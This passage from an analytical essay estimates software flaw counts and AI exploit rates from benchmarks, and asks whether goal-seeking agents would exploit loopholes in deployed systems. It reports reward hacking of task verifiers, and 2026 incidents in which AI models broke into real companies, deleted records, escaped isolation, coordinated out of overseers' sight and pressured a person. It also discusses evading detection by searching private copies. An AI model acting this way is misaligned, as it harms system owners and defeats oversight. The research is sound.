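and people find flaws as fast as programmers add them. The median age at discovery is (ln 2) / p, so curl's seven years would mean that people had been finding about 10% of the flaws each year. In 2023 to 2025 the project published fewer than 12 vulnerabilities a year. Dividing 12 by 10% gives about 120 hidden flaws at the start of 2026.

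If that were right, the 88 vulnerabilities of 2026 would make up most of the flaws that had been hidden in curl, but the median age of those remaining would have fallen only from about seven years to about six. A second year of equally hard searching would lower it to about three. A steady median in 2026 therefore rules out curl being nearly free of flaws, but searchers could still have removed a large share of them.

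The estimate of 120 is probably too low, because the model treats all flaws as equally easy to find. If the estimate is roughly right, curl's yearly count of published vulnerabilities should fall steeply in 2027, and the age of newly found flaws should fall too. If the project instead publishes another 80 vulnerabilities, many of them old, the original stock must have been much larger.

The age of new finds could also mislead in the other direction. If programmers started adding flaws much faster, most finds would be young even if none of the old flaws had gone. Stenberg therefore also watches how many bugs of all kinds the project fixes, which should fall as bugs run out. The team fixed nearly six bugs a day before the April release and roughly nine a day over about three weeks in November. Some of this increase comes from having more helpers, but there is no sign in these rates that the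 bugs are running out.

### New flaws from new code

Even a perfect search would cover only the code that existed when the search ended. Curl merges about 11 changes a day, and Stenberg acknowledges that any of them, including a fix, may introduce a new problem. At least four of the 18 vulnerabilities published in June had been in released versions for less than a year. People who search with AI now examine each set of fixes as soon as curl announces it, looking for mistakes in the fixes and for similar flaws nearby. The June release fixed three separate problems involving a dot at the end of a website's name.

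Changing the programming language would prevent some kinds of flaw. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl team had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November, 14 (17%) were mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would most likely have prevented. A Rust version would still have had the other 67. That autumn, somebody used AI agents to rewrite curl's 185,000 lines of C as 340,000 lines of Rust, reportedly for $8,600. While the agents worked, the original project fixed about 200 bugs and a few vulnerabilities, and the Rust version has none of those fixes. It may also have new flaws that nobody has looked for yet.

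In October Stenberg also saw a steep rise in proposed changes that people had written at least partly with AI. He welcomes good ones, but the quality varied, and he suspects that some contributors did not understand what their agents had produced. The project responded by limiting each person to two open proposals at a time. It also uses AI tools to review proposed changes, and these tools regularly catch bugs before the code is merged.

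Mozilla claims that defects are finite but raises a similar worry. If AI writes so much of a program that people can no longer understand it, bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. In the simple model above, the stock of flaws depends on the ratio of new flaws to the share that searchers find. If AI doubles both, the stock stays the same size, but developers have twice as many flaws to fix every year.

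## How many flaws can be turned into a working exploit

An attacker can use a flaw only if the vulnerable code is in the installed copy, is switched on, and can be reached by input from outside. The flaw must also let the attacker do something worthwhile, usually more than crash the program, despite the protections that compilers and operating systems add to most programs. Even then, the program may run in a sandbox that limits what an intruder can do after taking it over. In the formula for usable flaws, r (reachable) and e (exploitable) account for these constraints.

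Researchers have measured most of these filters, but on different software and often on flaws chosen because they looked promising. Multiplying the published shares together would therefore give a meaningless number. The separate shares are still useful, because some filters stop nearly all flaws and others stop very few.

### Code that never runs

Most programs contain a lot of library code that other people wrote, and a flaw in a library matters only if the program uses that part of it. In 2018 Pashchenko and colleagues looked at popular open-source Java libraries that depended on other libraries with known vulnerabilities. About 80% of the vulnerable dependencies were in the deployed software. The rest were not, for instance because developers needed them only for testing.

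Checking whether a program can reach the vulnerable code rules out far more flaws. Mir and colleagues (2023) studied Maven, the main public collection of Java packages. About a third of the packages depended, directly or through other packages, on one with a known vulnerability, but fewer than 1% of all packages had a chain of calls that led to the vulnerable code.

A chain of calls also only approximates what r measures. The true share would be lower if some programs call the vulnerable function only with data that no outsider controls, and higher if some choose at run time which function to call, in a way that the analysis can't follow. If the library is popular, a flaw that only one package in a hundred can reach may still be open to attack in thousands of programs.

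### One run on each of 7,000 entry points

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the later filters is the April 2026 test in which Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. Each model had one run per entry point to find a flaw and exploit it as far as it could. The researchers graded the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control over which instructions the program runs next (tier 5).

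Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1 and about 100 at tier 2. Mythos Preview did better at every level:

| Worst result | Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 | Share of entry points | Mythos Preview | Share of entry points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 250 to 275 | 3.6% to 3.9% | 595 | 8.5% |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.01% | a handful | about 0.1% |
| Tier 5 (full control) | 0 | 0% | 10 | 0.14% |

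Mythos Preview took full control at about one in 700 entry points. With only ten successes, the underlying rate per entry point could be anywhere from about one in 1,500 to one in 400. It caused roughly 610 crashes, and about one in 60 of them led to full control. The ten targets were separate and fully patched. If each belonged to a different project, Mythos Preview took over about 1% of the projects with one run per entry point.

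One run per entry point gives a lower bound on the number of flaws a model can exploit, because its results vary between runs. Suppose 100 of the entry points lead to a flaw that Mythos Preview can fully exploit, but it succeeds in 10% of its runs on each. One run on each would produce about ten successes, the number observed, while ten runs on each would produce at least one success on about 65 of them. The grading also records only the worst crash for each entry point, so the count misses a second exploitable flaw behind the same entry point.

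The figure is a lower bound for the test builds, but not necessarily for the software people use. A fuzzing harness may call a library in a way that no real program does. An attacker who controls which instruction runs next must also still make the program do something useful to them, and a deployed program may have protections that prevent this.

### Later models on a smaller set

Anthropic has since repeated the test on about 830 entry points in 228 projects, all chosen because some input was already known to crash them. It published results for the model Claude Mythos 5 in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 added a second set in September.

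| Model | Memory crash or worse | Able to write to memory it shouldn't, or worse | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 18.2% | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 31.1% | 12 (1.4%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 32.4% | 13 (1.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | not given | 4 (0.5%) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | not given | 17 (2.0%) |

These percentages can't be compared with the April ones. Mythos Preview's rate of full control was 0.14% in April and 1.4% on the smaller set, and the choice of entry points probably explains most of the difference.

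In the smaller set, about 40% of the crashes that Mythos 5 caused also let it write to memory it shouldn't. This is the best measurement of how often a crash can be turned into something more. Only about one in twenty of those cases led to full control, so a larger share drops out at this later step, after the model has already shown that the flaw is serious.

It also shows that exploitability depends on who attempts the exploit as well as on the flaw. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 caused crashes at almost the same share of entry points, but Mythos 5 took control of 13 and Opus 5 of four. The crash rate fell slightly from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, while the number of takeovers rose by four. Any value of e therefore needs a date and the name of whoever attempted the exploits. The September values may already be too low, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos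 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it is better at discovering vulnerabilities.

A crash can be all that somebody wants. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw could only stop a machine, but that would be enough to bring down a company's network. The neural network that played five-in-a-row won by exhausting its opponents' memory, without needing to control them.

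### Firefox: 2 exploits, then 181, then 245

In another of Anthropic's tests, the models start with known flaws. The test uses 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had caused in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. A model gets five trials for each kind, or 250 in total, and succeeds if its exploit copies a secret file, which JavaScript can't do by itself.

Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced one in 181 trials (72.4%) and got partway in another 29. Later, Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times, Opus 5 succeeded 131 times, Mythos 5 succeeded 221 times and Mythos 5.1 succeeded 245 times (98%).

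In the test, the models attacked the JavaScript engine without Firefox's other layers of defence, including the sandbox around the part of the browser that handles web pages. An exploit that passes the test would not, by itself, take over a Firefox user's computer.

The 98% is also a share of trials, so it doesn't show what share of flaws a model can exploit. Each trial begins from one kind of crash, but the model can look through all of them and use whichever is easiest. *Firefox 147*, a digest of Anthropic's April results, reports that Mythos Preview's exploits relied on four distinct bugs. If each of the 50 kinds of crash came from a different bug, that is 8% of the bugs. Without the two easiest bugs, the model's rate of full exploits dropped to 4.4%, although it still made at least partial progress in 85% of trials.

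A developer who wants to know how many of the 50 bugs are dangerous would find something like the 8% more useful. The 72%, or the 98% by September, is a better guide to whether an intruder with all 50 could get in.

### Several hundred known flaws, with protections off

ExploitGym, a test designed by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and several other institutions, covers a much wider range of software. Its first version had 898 fixed vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz projects, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to get its own code running on the target. In the standard setting, the usual protections are turned off.

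*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 of 898 cases (17%), and Opus 4.6 in 15 (under 2%). Not all of the 898 flaws can lead to this result, however skilled the attacker. The test's designers told Epoch AI that they thought 60% to 70% could, with the protections off. If the true figure is 65%, or about 584 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited roughly 27% of them.

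The designers estimated what is possible in principle, while the one crash in 60 from the April test is what one model achieved in a single attempt, on flaws it had to find for itself. The rate for a patient and well-funded attacker presumably lies between these two figures, which are very far apart.

Mythos Preview reached the secret in another 69 cases by a route other than the flaw it had been given. The designers didn't count these because they wanted to measure exploitation of a particular flaw, but an estimate of how open the software was should include them.

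A later version of ExploitGym contains 869 flaws to exploit. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on it with time limits of two and six hours, and reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited more of the flaws. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so an independent judge might reach a different count.

### Protections on, and the sandbox

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, leaves the protections on. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8 and gives the model a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch. Software checks the result at 16 stages. One of the later stages is escaping V8's own sandbox, which walls off the memory that holds a web page's objects, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses.

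Every model that Cheng and colleagues tested could trigger the flaws. Models from Opus 4.6 onwards also made some progress inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it, which it did for more than half the flaws. Mythos Preview ran its own code in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the same set-up, and the next-best entry on the public scoreboard, which used its own software, did so in two cases.

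By September, Mythos 5.1 was succeeding in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Each of the 41 flaws had ten runs, so the successes must cover at least 23 flaws, or 56%. The protections and the V8 sandbox together therefore stopped nearly all attempts by most models in the spring, but less than half of those by the strongest model in the autumn.

These shares are far higher than those for OSS-Fuzz, mainly because the flaws are unusual. Epoch AI describes them as known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code, so they had passed most of the filters before the test began. The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary memory error from a fuzzer's list can be turned into a working exploit.

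Success in ExploitBench roughly equals taking over one browser tab. The operating system usually puts another sandbox around the tab, and the evidence about that layer consists of single cases. Carlini and colleagues describe a browser exploit by Mythos Preview that got through both layers, but they don't give the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate. The model also found a flaw in a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared computers. The flaw could easily crash the whole computer, but the model could not produce a working exploit that did more.

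Tests like these may also count an exploit that works half the time as a success, though real attackers sometimes get only one attempt before somebody notices. For one V8 flaw, the publicly known exploits relied on chance, while Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee had earlier discussed the approach it used with someone who had written a public exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

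Nearly all of this evidence comes from memory errors, and the filters are much weaker for logic errors. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency. Given eight tries at each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, for a total of $35 million. Real attackers had already exploited all of them, so a high score was to be expected. But an attacker doesn't have to guess a memory layout or escape a sandbox to exploit a contract that pays the wrong person. The same is true of the courier firm's unchecked log, for which e is close to 1.

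### The flaws attackers are known to use

Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of published vulnerabilities. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to it in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. That is 0.3% of the CVE records published in 2026 and about 0.5% for 2025, whether the 224 covers the whole year or only the same months. The percentages are also approximate because some additions are flaws published years earlier.

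Other sources give different shares. Jacobs and colleagues did the research that led to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will soon use a given flaw. They found attacks on about 5% of some 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018, ten times the share in CISA's catalogue. Their share is higher partly because their data came largely from sensors that detect attempted attacks, including failed ones, while CISA requires reliable evidence and a remedy that organisations can apply. Google's threat researchers count only zero-days, flaws that attackers used before a fix existed. They found 98 in 2023 and 75 in 2024, the latter equal to about 0.2% of the records published that year.

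None of these figures is a good estimate of e. An attacker with one reliable exploit for a common product can use it on every organisation that hasn't installed the fix, and has little reason to build a second. Stolen passwords may be cheaper than using or building an exploit. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws, and advises defenders to rank flaws by exposure and potential damage as well as by the likelihood of exploitation. The number of Cisco flaws added to the catalogue rose from 7 to 22 in a year. Cisco's equipment often stands between an organisation's network and the internet, which makes it an attractive target.

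The 2026 figures are also evidence that the share of flaws exploited doesn't measure how hard flaws are to exploit. The number of exploited flaws rose by 45% while the number of CVE records rose by 150%, so the exploited share fell by roughly two-fifths. Yet in the same year, models went from two Firefox exploits to 245. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. The share more likely fell because defenders' searches filled the catalogue with flaws that attackers had no use for, or because people patched flaws before attackers got to them.

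The known cases also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. In the private collection of exploits that RAND studied, few of the underlying flaws became public within a year. An attack that used one of these flaws before it became public would probably be missing from a list of known attacks.

Severity scores can't replace evidence of exploitation. Of 27 AI findings discussed in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, 14 had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high. Ratings can also be too low, especially when the danger comes from combining two flaws.

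### Minor flaws in combination

Suppose the courier firm repairs its log so that the log accepts a correction only if the message contains the number of a real handset. This check is weak but tolerable because the numbers are secret. Later somebody notices that the lookup page shows the number of the handset that delivered each parcel. On its own, this leak is minor because the number means nothing to customers. A reviewer who rated the two flaws separately would give both a low priority, but anyone who knows about both can rewrite the delivery times.

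Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks tested Mythos Preview on their own code and saw it combine low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first. Both companies were Anthropic's partners and had free use of the model, so they are not neutral sources. Their account is consistent with the browser exploit that got through two sandboxes, which needed four separate vulnerabilities.

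The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws. Twenty minor flaws make 190 pairs and 4,845 groups of four. If 1% of the pairs make a working exploit, there are about two exploits, although testing each flaw separately would find none.

Fixing flaws also reduces the number of possible combinations by a larger share than the number of flaws. If developers fix ten of the twenty, 45 of the 190 pairs survive, or about a quarter, but only 210 of the 4,845 groups of four, or about one in 23. An attacker who depends on long chains therefore runs out of options well before every flaw is fixed. This is one reason to fix minor flaws even when many others will remain.

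Counting flaws individually can also exaggerate the danger. If a browser has ten flaws that each let an attacker take over a tab, and one that lets the attacker escape the sandbox around it, the count is eleven exploitable vulnerabilities. But an attacker using any of the ten needs the same escape to do damage outside the tab, so fixing that one flaw prevents all such damage. Some of the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 depended on another flaw in this way.

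An attack on a computer network can combine software bugs with other weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks with outdated programs, configuration errors and reused passwords. In results that Anthropic published in June, Mythos 5 completed an attack on one simulated company network in six of ten attempts. No model completed the attack on a similar network that had antivirus software on every machine, old protocols switched off and signed traffic, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. Only Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

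These networks were small, the models started with a foothold inside them, and nobody responded to the alarms. Even so, the hardened network shows how a modest defence can stop an attack that requires many steps. If each of 23 steps works 95% of the time and a single failure ends the attempt, only about 31% of attempts succeed. At 80% per step, fewer than 1% succeed.

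## Whether a security flaw is a loophole for an agent pursuing a goal

Even a flaw that an agent can exploit is no use to it unless the effect helps it meet its goal. The worry that agents will treat deployed software as they have treated simulators rests on an argument with several steps:

1. Agents that search for high scores in simulators often exploit the simulators' bugs.
2. Simulators are ordinary software. People build deployed systems in the same way, and many of those systems are larger.
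3. Deployed systems therefore contain many flaws that an automated search can find.
4. Some of these flaws would help an agent meet its measured goal.
5. An agent at work in a deployed system could find and use them.
6. Agents at work in deployed systems will therefore exploit loopholes too.

AI searches have found serious flaws in Firefox, OpenBSD and curl, which are among the world's best-tested programs, so deployed systems almost certainly contain flaws that a search can find. The other steps in the argument are harder to establish.

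### Bugs in physics engines and driving simulators

Researchers who test self-driving software allow for bugs in the simulator too. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) notes that the driving simulator LGSVL has bugs "just like any software". The researchers compared the sensor data at several points to make sure that simulator bugs had not caused the reported faults.

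The best measurements come from *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023), which fuzzed four physics engines made by Google, NVIDIA, Taichi Graphics and Stanford. A physics engine calculates how simulated objects move, and physics errors rarely crash it, so the fuzzer checks the results against physical laws. For example, in a predictable system without friction, two different starting states can't lead to exactly the same end state. The fuzzer also checks gradients, which learning algorithms use to work out how a small change at the start would alter the result.

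Xiao and colleagues tried 10,000 inputs in each of eight settings, which took 192 hours. Of these 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4%) gave wrong results. The 341 cases with no obvious error pattern may be false alarms, and excluding them lowers the rate to 7.0%. By the time they published, they had identified seven underlying bugs with the developers' help. The engines have tens to hundreds of thousands of lines each. If they average 100,000, seven bugs come to about 0.02 per KLOC. That is far below Coverity's 0.61 for open-source code, mainly because nobody had traced most of the errors to their causes.

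Most of these bugs would not obviously help an agent. The paper describes one from each engine. Stanford's engine applied each push twice when several objects collided at once, and an agent rewarded for jumping could use the extra momentum. The bugs in the Taichi and NVIDIA engines produced wrong or missing gradients, which would make it harder for an agent to learn. Google's engine detected contact between objects only at the end of each time step, and a user had complained that this led to poor training results.

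*DriveFuzz* (2022) found 31 bugs across two driving programs and three in the driving simulator CARLA. The fuzzer was looking for bad driving, so these counts are not a reliable comparison of how many bugs the simulator and the driving programs contain. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests gave inconsistent results.

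These studies support the claim that simulators are ordinary software, but simulators also contain deliberate approximations, such as the coarse time steps that Cheney's soft robots exploited. A payment system doesn't need to approximate its sums. A simulator may therefore have more loopholes per line for an agent to exploit than a payment system with the same number of coding mistakes.

### Tasks that agents can pass by unintended means

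AI agents are often trained and tested on virtual computers, where a program called a verifier checks whether they have completed a task. Several audits in 2026 measured how often an agent can satisfy the verifier without doing the task.

In June 2026, Zhong, Segal and colleagues told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five collections, without showing them the verifier's code (*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*). The models cheated on 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of command-line work. In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported more cheating, on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) and 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

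That rise more likely comes from how the researchers judged the attempts or assigned them to tasks than from better models. Both papers report 3,632 successful cheats, so they seem to rely on the same runs. Removing duplicates from the 1,968 tasks leaves 1,860.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows that the number of loopholes found depends on the model searching for them. Rajan used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to repair a bug in a real open-source program, and looked for repairs that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 found such repairs for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. Both had seen part of the correct repair. Without that help, the newer model's rate was 32.0%. Some of the differences were minor, and even with help, the newer model's repairs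 gave a different result on a case mentioned in the task for only 21.8% of tasks.

Rajan also tried 61 science tasks, and the attacking model passed none of them by cheating. The rate therefore ranges from zero to more than half, depending on the tests and the attacker.

Most successful cheats did not involve a security flaw. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 3,632 cheats into overlapping categories. In 62%, the agent's program passed the tests but did no real work; in 29%, the agent made up the expected output; in 12%, it replaced or altered system tools; and in 2%, it weakened security. A list of every known vulnerability on the test computers would not have included most of these loopholes.

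### Whether the rates can be compared

The figures for simulators, test environments and deployed software count different things:

| What researchers tested | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four physics engines | Inputs that gave wrong physics | 7.4% of 80,000 |
| Simulated driving tests | Tests with inconsistent results | 1% to 5% |
| Command-line tasks | Tasks that a model could pass by cheating | 16% to 22% of about 1,900 |
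| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks that accepted a wrong repair | 22.4% or 57.8% of 49 |
| Science tasks | Tasks that a model could pass by cheating | 0% of 61 |
| OSS-Fuzz entry points | Entry points where Mythos Preview took full control | 0.14% of about 7,000 |

We can't convert these figures into flaws per line, because one bug in a physics engine can spoil hundreds of inputs, and one careless habit among task writers can leave dozens of tasks open to exploitation. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) uses yet another unit, flaws per collection of agent tasks. According to Rajan, it found 219 flaws in ten collections, an average of about 22.

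The rates for command-line tasks and OSS-Fuzz come closest to being comparable, since both give the share of targets that a model could exploit with a certain amount of effort. The command-line rate is more than 100 times the OSS-Fuzz rate, but Bercovich and colleagues ran over 40,000 trials, more than 20 per task, while Mythos Preview had one run at each entry point. Fooling a test is also much easier than taking full control of a program.

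Attackers and defenders have searched the libraries in OSS-Fuzz for years. Verifiers, by contrast, are usually small scripts, and Bercovich and colleagues note that task writers often write them in a hurry, without anyone trying to break them. The courier firm's daily average is probably more like such a script than like Firefox. Many organisations judge their work by similar figures, and nobody has published a count of the flaws in those figures.

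### Which flaws serve a goal

Most flaws, like the courier firm's address leak, don't help an agent achieve a particular goal, and this is the strongest reason to doubt the argument. A route planner gains nothing by crashing a web browser, reading a stranger's email or stopping a video player.

This share, g in the formula for usable flaws, depends on the agent's goal, so it can change even when the code doesn't. If the firm also starts scoring the planner on the number of complaints, a flaw that lets the planner block the complaints page becomes useful.

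Flaws that give full control of a machine are an exception, because they serve almost any goal if the score is on that machine or on one reachable from it. Suppose an outsider can exploit 1,000 flaws in a system. Of these, 990 can only crash something, which helps the agent in 1% of cases. The other ten give full control, five of them over machines that can change the score. About 15 flaws are then useful to the agent, and a third of them are among the ten that give full control. Fixing those ten would remove more useful flaws than fixing several hundred of the others.

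An agent may also break into a system because it wrongly expects this to help it reach its goal. The harm to the system's owner is the same as if the flaw had been a real loophole.

### Trials, feedback and getting caught

In a simulator, an agent can run millions of trials, get a score after each and start again from the same state. The courier firm's planner gets one score a day and can't start over after a bad day.

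The score is also noisy. Suppose the firm makes 200 deliveries a day with an average of 30 minutes, and the planner happens to hold one van back until minute 256, which the log stores as zero. The daily average falls by 0.15 minutes. If traffic shifts the daily average by about two minutes either way, the planner would have to repeat the trick for roughly 700 days before the uncertainty in its average fell to half of the 0.15-minute gain. But if the planner can read individual log entries, it can discover the trick from a single zero.

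Real systems can also shut an agent out. If each attempt has a chance p of finding a useful flaw and a chance c of getting the agent caught, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is roughly

p / (p + c)

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the agent can't get caught, it will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. If it gets caught on one attempt in 100, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about one in 10,000. The risk of getting caught therefore makes a much bigger difference between simulators and deployed systems than any plausible difference in flaw density.

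The calculation assumes that the agent has to experiment on the live system. Much deployed software is open source or on sale, so an agent could search a copy without anyone noticing and then make a single attempt on the real system. If the copy has the same flaw as the live version and the exploit works half the time, the agent has a 50% chance of success, however closely the owner watches for repeated attempts. An agent employed to maintain the software may already have the code.

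Zeng and colleagues measured how much it helps to see the code. They took 102 command-line tasks and had models attack them, with and without access to the verifier's source. They then used weaker models to find and repair weaknesses in the verifiers, and repeated the attacks. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Verifier | Success per attempt without the code | Success per attempt with the code |
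|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| After repair | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Access to the code made little difference when the verifiers were weak but a fivefold difference after they were repaired, so much of the repaired verifiers' protection came from keeping the code secret. The repairs worked well against an attacker without the code, and Opus 5 could still complete the tasks honestly about as often as before (91.2% of attempts, compared with 93.1%).

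But a copy of a program usually lacks the real system's data, passwords and settings, and a program that an organisation wrote for itself may not be available to copy. The agent also needs the time and computing power for a private search unrelated to its official task.

### What happens outside the software

Some of what an agent affects is not software. In Feldt's simulator, an enormous braking force overflowed and became zero. On a real ship, the same controller would have torn the aircraft apart, because a physical force can't overflow. Similarly, a bug in a navigation program can't make a truck arrive before it has driven the distance.

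But the agent's score still comes from sensors, databases and reports. If the force sensor on the ship had the same fault as Feldt's simulator, it would record a gentle landing even though the aircraft had been destroyed. Many tricks that work in a simulator are physically impossible, but an agent can still exploit the way people measure the result. Cases like this are arguably worse than the simulated ones, because the damage is real and doesn't show in the score.

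Rules, contracts and people's habits also have loopholes, such as the former Double Irish tax arrangement, and CVE records don't cover them. Flaw counts therefore understate the number of loopholes by leaving out those that aren't security flaws, but also overstate it by including security flaws that are useless for the agent's goal. The two errors are independent, so they will cancel out only by luck.

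### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic described four incidents involving seven runs. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional organisation's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

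Meta reported in August that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, reportedly without retrieving any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

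All of these cases involved the same testing company, Irregular, whose misconfigured tests exposed models from four companies, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. They do show that ordinary organisations had weaknesses that a model could reach and exploit from the internet, in some cases with no human directing it. Some of the access came from leaked passwords and similar credentials rather than software bugs.

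These cases are much weaker evidence that an agent would look for flaws while doing ordinary work. The models had been told to attack a computer, and their main error was attacking the wrong one. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as severe.

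That search is reassuring but limited. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find agents exploiting flaws inside a closed test environment. Most of the 481 million runs presumably had no internet access, so dividing seven by 481 million would greatly understate how often agents with access misbehave. Anthropic is also judging its own models, although it has given METR, which evaluates AI models, access for an independent investigation.

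An OpenAI case is closer to the argument about loopholes. In July, OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym, the test of exploiting known flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that some of them broke out of their isolated computers and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. They used real security flaws to improve a score, much as the evolved creatures used flaws in Sims's simulator.

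However, the attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the answer that the test asked for. They had read that the public version of ExploitGym also checks how a model got its answer, but OpenAI's version did not check this. The flaws at Hugging Face were therefore not loopholes by the definition used here, although the agents exploited them because they expected a benefit.

The agents mostly turned to these methods when they were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. This suggests that an impossible target may be more dangerous than a difficult one. If the courier firm demands an average that no honest route can achieve, the planner can meet it only by cheating.

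The case also tests the objection that real systems catch intruders. Hugging Face shut the agents out after two days and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Inside OpenAI, agents first left messages for each other in a shared service on 12 May, but the alert that led investigators to the full extent of the activity came 68 days later, on 19 July. Some staff had noticed parts of it in May but didn't see how serious it was. The agents also shared what they found, so one agent's success helped many others, and shutting down a single agent would not have undone it.

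The models ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, attempts to compromise its systems were more than 100 times rarer. An estimate based on the July incident would therefore be far too high for most deployed agents.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents could also exploit people. Ortutay reports that in one of the institute's security tests, an agent created fake online identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. The institute had allowed internet access on purpose, so the incident did not result from a misconfiguration.

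### Loopholes in ordinary tasks

Almost every step of the argument holds in one case where the agent's task was ordinary programming rather than hacking. OpenAI found that an agent told to recreate a software package had used an unknown vulnerability in its testing interface to copy the original, and had received a high reward. This happened in training, so it isn't evidence about a deployed system, but the vulnerability was real.

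Other cases involved no security flaw. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent being trained on search tasks learned to write answers that confused the model grading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business simulation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. OpenAI says that most cheating it sees involves simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website, but that more complex attempts became more common during one training run.

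Some studies also cover agents that nobody had told to cheat. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Rajan examined 873 repairs that other researchers had used to train a coding model because the repairs passed their tests. An AI reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong. One detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table, which can hardly have been an accident, but others may have been honest mistakes that the tests missed. According to Rajan, *TestJack* (2026) refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs by writing stricter tests, but some of those may also have been honest mistakes.

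Agents that can exploit a flaw when told to do not necessarily exploit it in ordinary runs. With one attempt per task, Rajan's attacker could cheat on 9 of 112 tasks (8%) in DeepSWE, a programming test. Of 1,344 passing answers that models had submitted to DeepSWE's public leaderboard, the reviewer judged only 12 (0.9%) to be wrong. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the first is a share of tasks and the second a share of answers, but they suggest that models cheat much less in ordinary runs than the flaws would allow.

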